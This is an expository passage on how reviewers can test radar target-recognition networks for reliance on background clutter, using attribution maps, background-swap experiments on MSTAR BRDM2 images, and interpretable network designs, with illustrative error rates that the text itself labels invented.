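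A review team could measure its own detection and false-alarm rates by training some faulty networks on images where each vehicle always appears on the same ground, and others on images where the ground has been swapped between vehicles. The team would then read the attribution maps without knowing how each network was trained. This would take many networks, because even if the team caught 12 of 20 faulty ones, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 39% to 78%.

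Several maps are more useful than one only if their errors are independent. At the invented rates, three independent alarms would raise the estimated chance of a fault from 30% to 59%. If the three methods always agree because they all favour bright objects, the estimate would rise only to 39%, the same as with one alarm.

How much a clean map should reassure a reviewer also depends on how likely reliance on clutter was beforehand. Li, Yang and colleagues found it in all eight of their MSTAR networks, so a reviewer might start by assuming a 90% chance that a new MSTAR network relies on clutter too. With the same invented error rates, a clean map would lower that chance only to 86%. Panati and colleagues' maps would have needed much lower error rates to justify the conclusion that clutter plays no role.

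### A review sequence

A direct test can be far more accurate than a map. Suppose that exchanging the backgrounds exposes 95% of faulty classifiers and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, again invented rates. A bad result raises the chance of a fault from 30% to 89% without any map, and to 92% if a map had already raised an alarm and the errors are independent. The map adds very little to the verdict, so its main use is to suggest which direct tests to run. That gives a review four steps:

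| Step | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List suspected features | Which clues the data might contain | Whether the network uses them |
| Inspect many maps, by class and site | Further suspects, and classes that look unusual | Whether the maps are faithful |
| Intervene on each suspect | Whether the network's answers depend on it | Suspects that nobody listed |
| Test on data from new sites | How well the network works there | Why it fails, if it fails |

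The BRDM2, a wheeled scout car, is a good MSTAR class to try this on, because covering its surroundings reduced the performance of Belloni and colleagues' network more than covering the vehicle did. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists 298 training images and 274 test images of the BRDM2, all of the same vehicle, serial number E71.

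**Suspected features.** Someone who knows how the images were collected should write the list before anyone looks at a map, since it is easy to dismiss a coloured patch that nobody has named as a suspect. For the BRDM2, the list would include:

- the brightness of the ground relative to the vehicle
- the texture of the ground
- traces of image processing near the edges of the crop
- dents, fittings or stowed equipment peculiar to E71

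The last item is hard to detect because it lies on the target. If a network recognised E71 by a dent, a faithful map would highlight the vehicle and look excellent, and the network would pass every background test. Only images of another BRDM2 could reveal the problem.

The reviewer picks an attribution method that passes a sound randomisation test, maps all 274 BRDM2 test images, and adds up the scores for target, shadow and clutter in each. The reviewer also maps images of other vehicles that the network mistakes for a BRDM2. A small sample could miss occasional reliance on clutter. If the network relies on clutter in one image out of ten, a random sample of ten images will include none of these 35% of the time, and a sample of thirty will include none 4% of the time.

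Comparing sites is harder because most public MSTAR images come from a single grassland. With images from more sites, the reviewer would look for a vehicle where the surrounding clutter receives, say, 10% of the attribution at one site and 40% at another.

**Interventions.** The clutter-only test can show whether the ground identifies the BRDM2 in this dataset. To find out whether the supplied network uses the ground, the reviewer runs it on exchanged backgrounds. Here are some invented results:

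| BRDM2 test images | Recognised, out of 274 |
|---|---|
| Original | 271 |
| Moved onto ground from other BRDM2 images | 263 |
| Moved onto ground from other classes | 200 |

Cutting and pasting accounts for the loss of 8 correct identifications, or 3 percentage points. Losing the BRDM2's own ground accounts for a further 63, or 23 points. The reverse test puts the other vehicles on BRDM2 ground. The standard test set, with one vehicle per class, has 2,151 images of these other vehicles. If the classifier answers "BRDM2" more often when their ground is replaced, the ground can also cause false identifications.

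Ground from other classes may bias the classifier towards those classes. MSTAR also includes scenes without vehicles, taken by the same sensor at the same resolution, and *EMWaveNet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) placed vehicles in such scenes to test a complete recognition system. A reviewer could use this ground, which belongs to no class, as long as it replaces the original clutter, because adding new echoes on top would leave the old clue in place.

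Equalising the signal-to-clutter ratio, as Li, Yang and colleagues did, then helps to separate brightness from texture:

| Exchanged ground | Equalised ratio | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large loss | Large loss | The network uses the relative brightness of the ground, perhaps with its texture |
| Large loss | Little loss | It uses the texture, or another pattern in the ground |
| Little loss | Large loss | The rescaling itself disturbs the network |
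| Little loss | Little loss | It depends little on the ground in these scenes |

To assess the classifier for new sites, the reviewer needs images of a different BRDM2 on different ground. MSTAR does not have these, and ATRNet-STAR contains only civilian vehicles. Without such images, the evidence could at most support use on similar grassland, and only if other BRDM2s look like E71.

Shaya's network performed poorly in new ATRNet-STAR scenes even without most of the background, so a poor result at a new site does not prove that the ground caused it. Running the test on both whole and tightly cropped images would show how much of the drop in performance is due to the wider background.

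Developers will also retrain the network. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, Directive 3000.09 requires developers to demonstrate that they can reprogram the weapon quickly before it enters service. Retraining can change which features a network uses, so the reviewer has to repeat at least the interventions after each update.

### Networks built to be interpretable

Developers could avoid some of this work by building networks that people can interpret directly. Cynthia Rudin argues for this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She says a separate explanation can't match a network on every input, because an explanation that did could replace the network. She also disputes the common belief that interpretable models have to be less accurate.

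The radar method of Wang and colleagues follows this approach. It has four main steps:

1. Describe the radar image as a sum of echoes from simple shapes, such as cylinders, edges and corners where two or three plates meet.
2. Group the echoes into a few components, usually six.
3. Train a network to split its internal features into parts that match these components.
4. Multiply the parts by learned weights and add them up to get the class scores.

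The paper compares the method's last step to recognising an apple by adding 0.35 × red, 0.40 × round and 0.25 × small. The method reached 99.96% accuracy on MSTAR with 220 training images per class and 92.25% with ten, so its readability did not reduce accuracy much. A reviewer can see exactly how much each part added to a score without hiding any pixels or choosing a baseline for them.

A readable structure can still encode a spurious feature. The components are named after shapes, which may not belong to the vehicle. For example, a tree trunk and the ground form a corner much as two steel plates do. With six components, the final layer receives seven sets of features, which, according to the paper's equations, include whatever is left after subtracting the components. That remainder could contain information about the grass.

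The paper's checks don't rule out the possibility that the network used the ground. They measure how similar the components are within a class, how accurately the features split into components, and whether the weights differ between classes. A network that used the ground could do well on all three, since the ground is also similar within a class.

EMWaveNet is readable in another sense, because Li and colleagues can give the physical meaning of each of its parameters. It treats the radar image as a wave and passes it through layers that each change the wave's strength and phase at every point. The last layer has one region per class, and the network picks the class whose region receives the most energy. A network with ten layers of 256 by 256 points has about 1.31 million parameters, compared with 11.69 million for ResNet18. But knowing that one parameter slightly delays the wave at a point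 in the fourth layer doesn't help a reviewer judge whether the grass affects the classification.

Its 99.58% accuracy on MSTAR doesn't help either. The training and test images share the same ground, and all were taken at a 17-degree depression angle, which makes the test even easier than the standard one.

EMWaveNet was also tested on images with radar echoes from a forest added to the central 88 by 88 pixels, where the vehicle is. At the highest level of masking, 90%, it scored 59.5%, compared with 35.6% for the best of five other networks. It may therefore be able to recognise a vehicle through heavy interference. However, the test left the surrounding ring of clutter unaltered, and Shaya's network could identify most MSTAR vehicles from a narrower ring. Neither EMWaveNet nor the two-stage method was tested on clutter alone or with exchanged backgrounds, so it is unclear how much either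 depends on the ground.

Interpretable networks would help more if their parts matched the reviewer's question. For example, the rule "vehicle brightness minus ground brightness, in decibels" is a spurious way to tell the BRDM2 from the T62, but anyone who reads it can see that it uses the ground. A radar network with separate, clearly bounded inputs for target, shadow and clutter would have the same advantage, although a fault within the target region, such as E71's dent, would still be hard to spot.

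### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Imperfect maps can still be worth making, because the hypotheses they suggest don't have to be right very often if they are easy to test. LRP maps led researchers to suspect that a classifier was relying on the source tag in horse photographs, and they confirmed this with little effort by cutting and pasting the tag. If a map raises a false alarm about a patch of grass, the reviewer only has to do one more background swap.

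Maps can also help a reviewer who doesn't have time to test every classifier. In the invented example, suppose the reviewer has time for 460 background swaps and each gives the right answer. The reviewer would find 180 faulty classifiers by testing those with alarms, compared with about 138 by testing 460 at random. This is a useful gain, but 120 faulty classifiers with clean maps would go untested.

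This argument is weakest for clutter in MSTAR. Reviewers already know to suspect clutter, so a map that highlights the grass tells them nothing new. Maps are most useful when nobody suspects the feature, but in the experiments with planted features, they were least dependable in that case, at least for diffuse features such as a blurred background.

A clean map is the greater danger because it can lead a reviewer to skip a test. The risk is higher if the map comes from the developer, who may have altered the network to produce it. A sensible policy is to use maps as a reason to add tests but never to remove them. Under that policy, Panati and colleagues' network would still have needed a background-swap test despite its clean maps.
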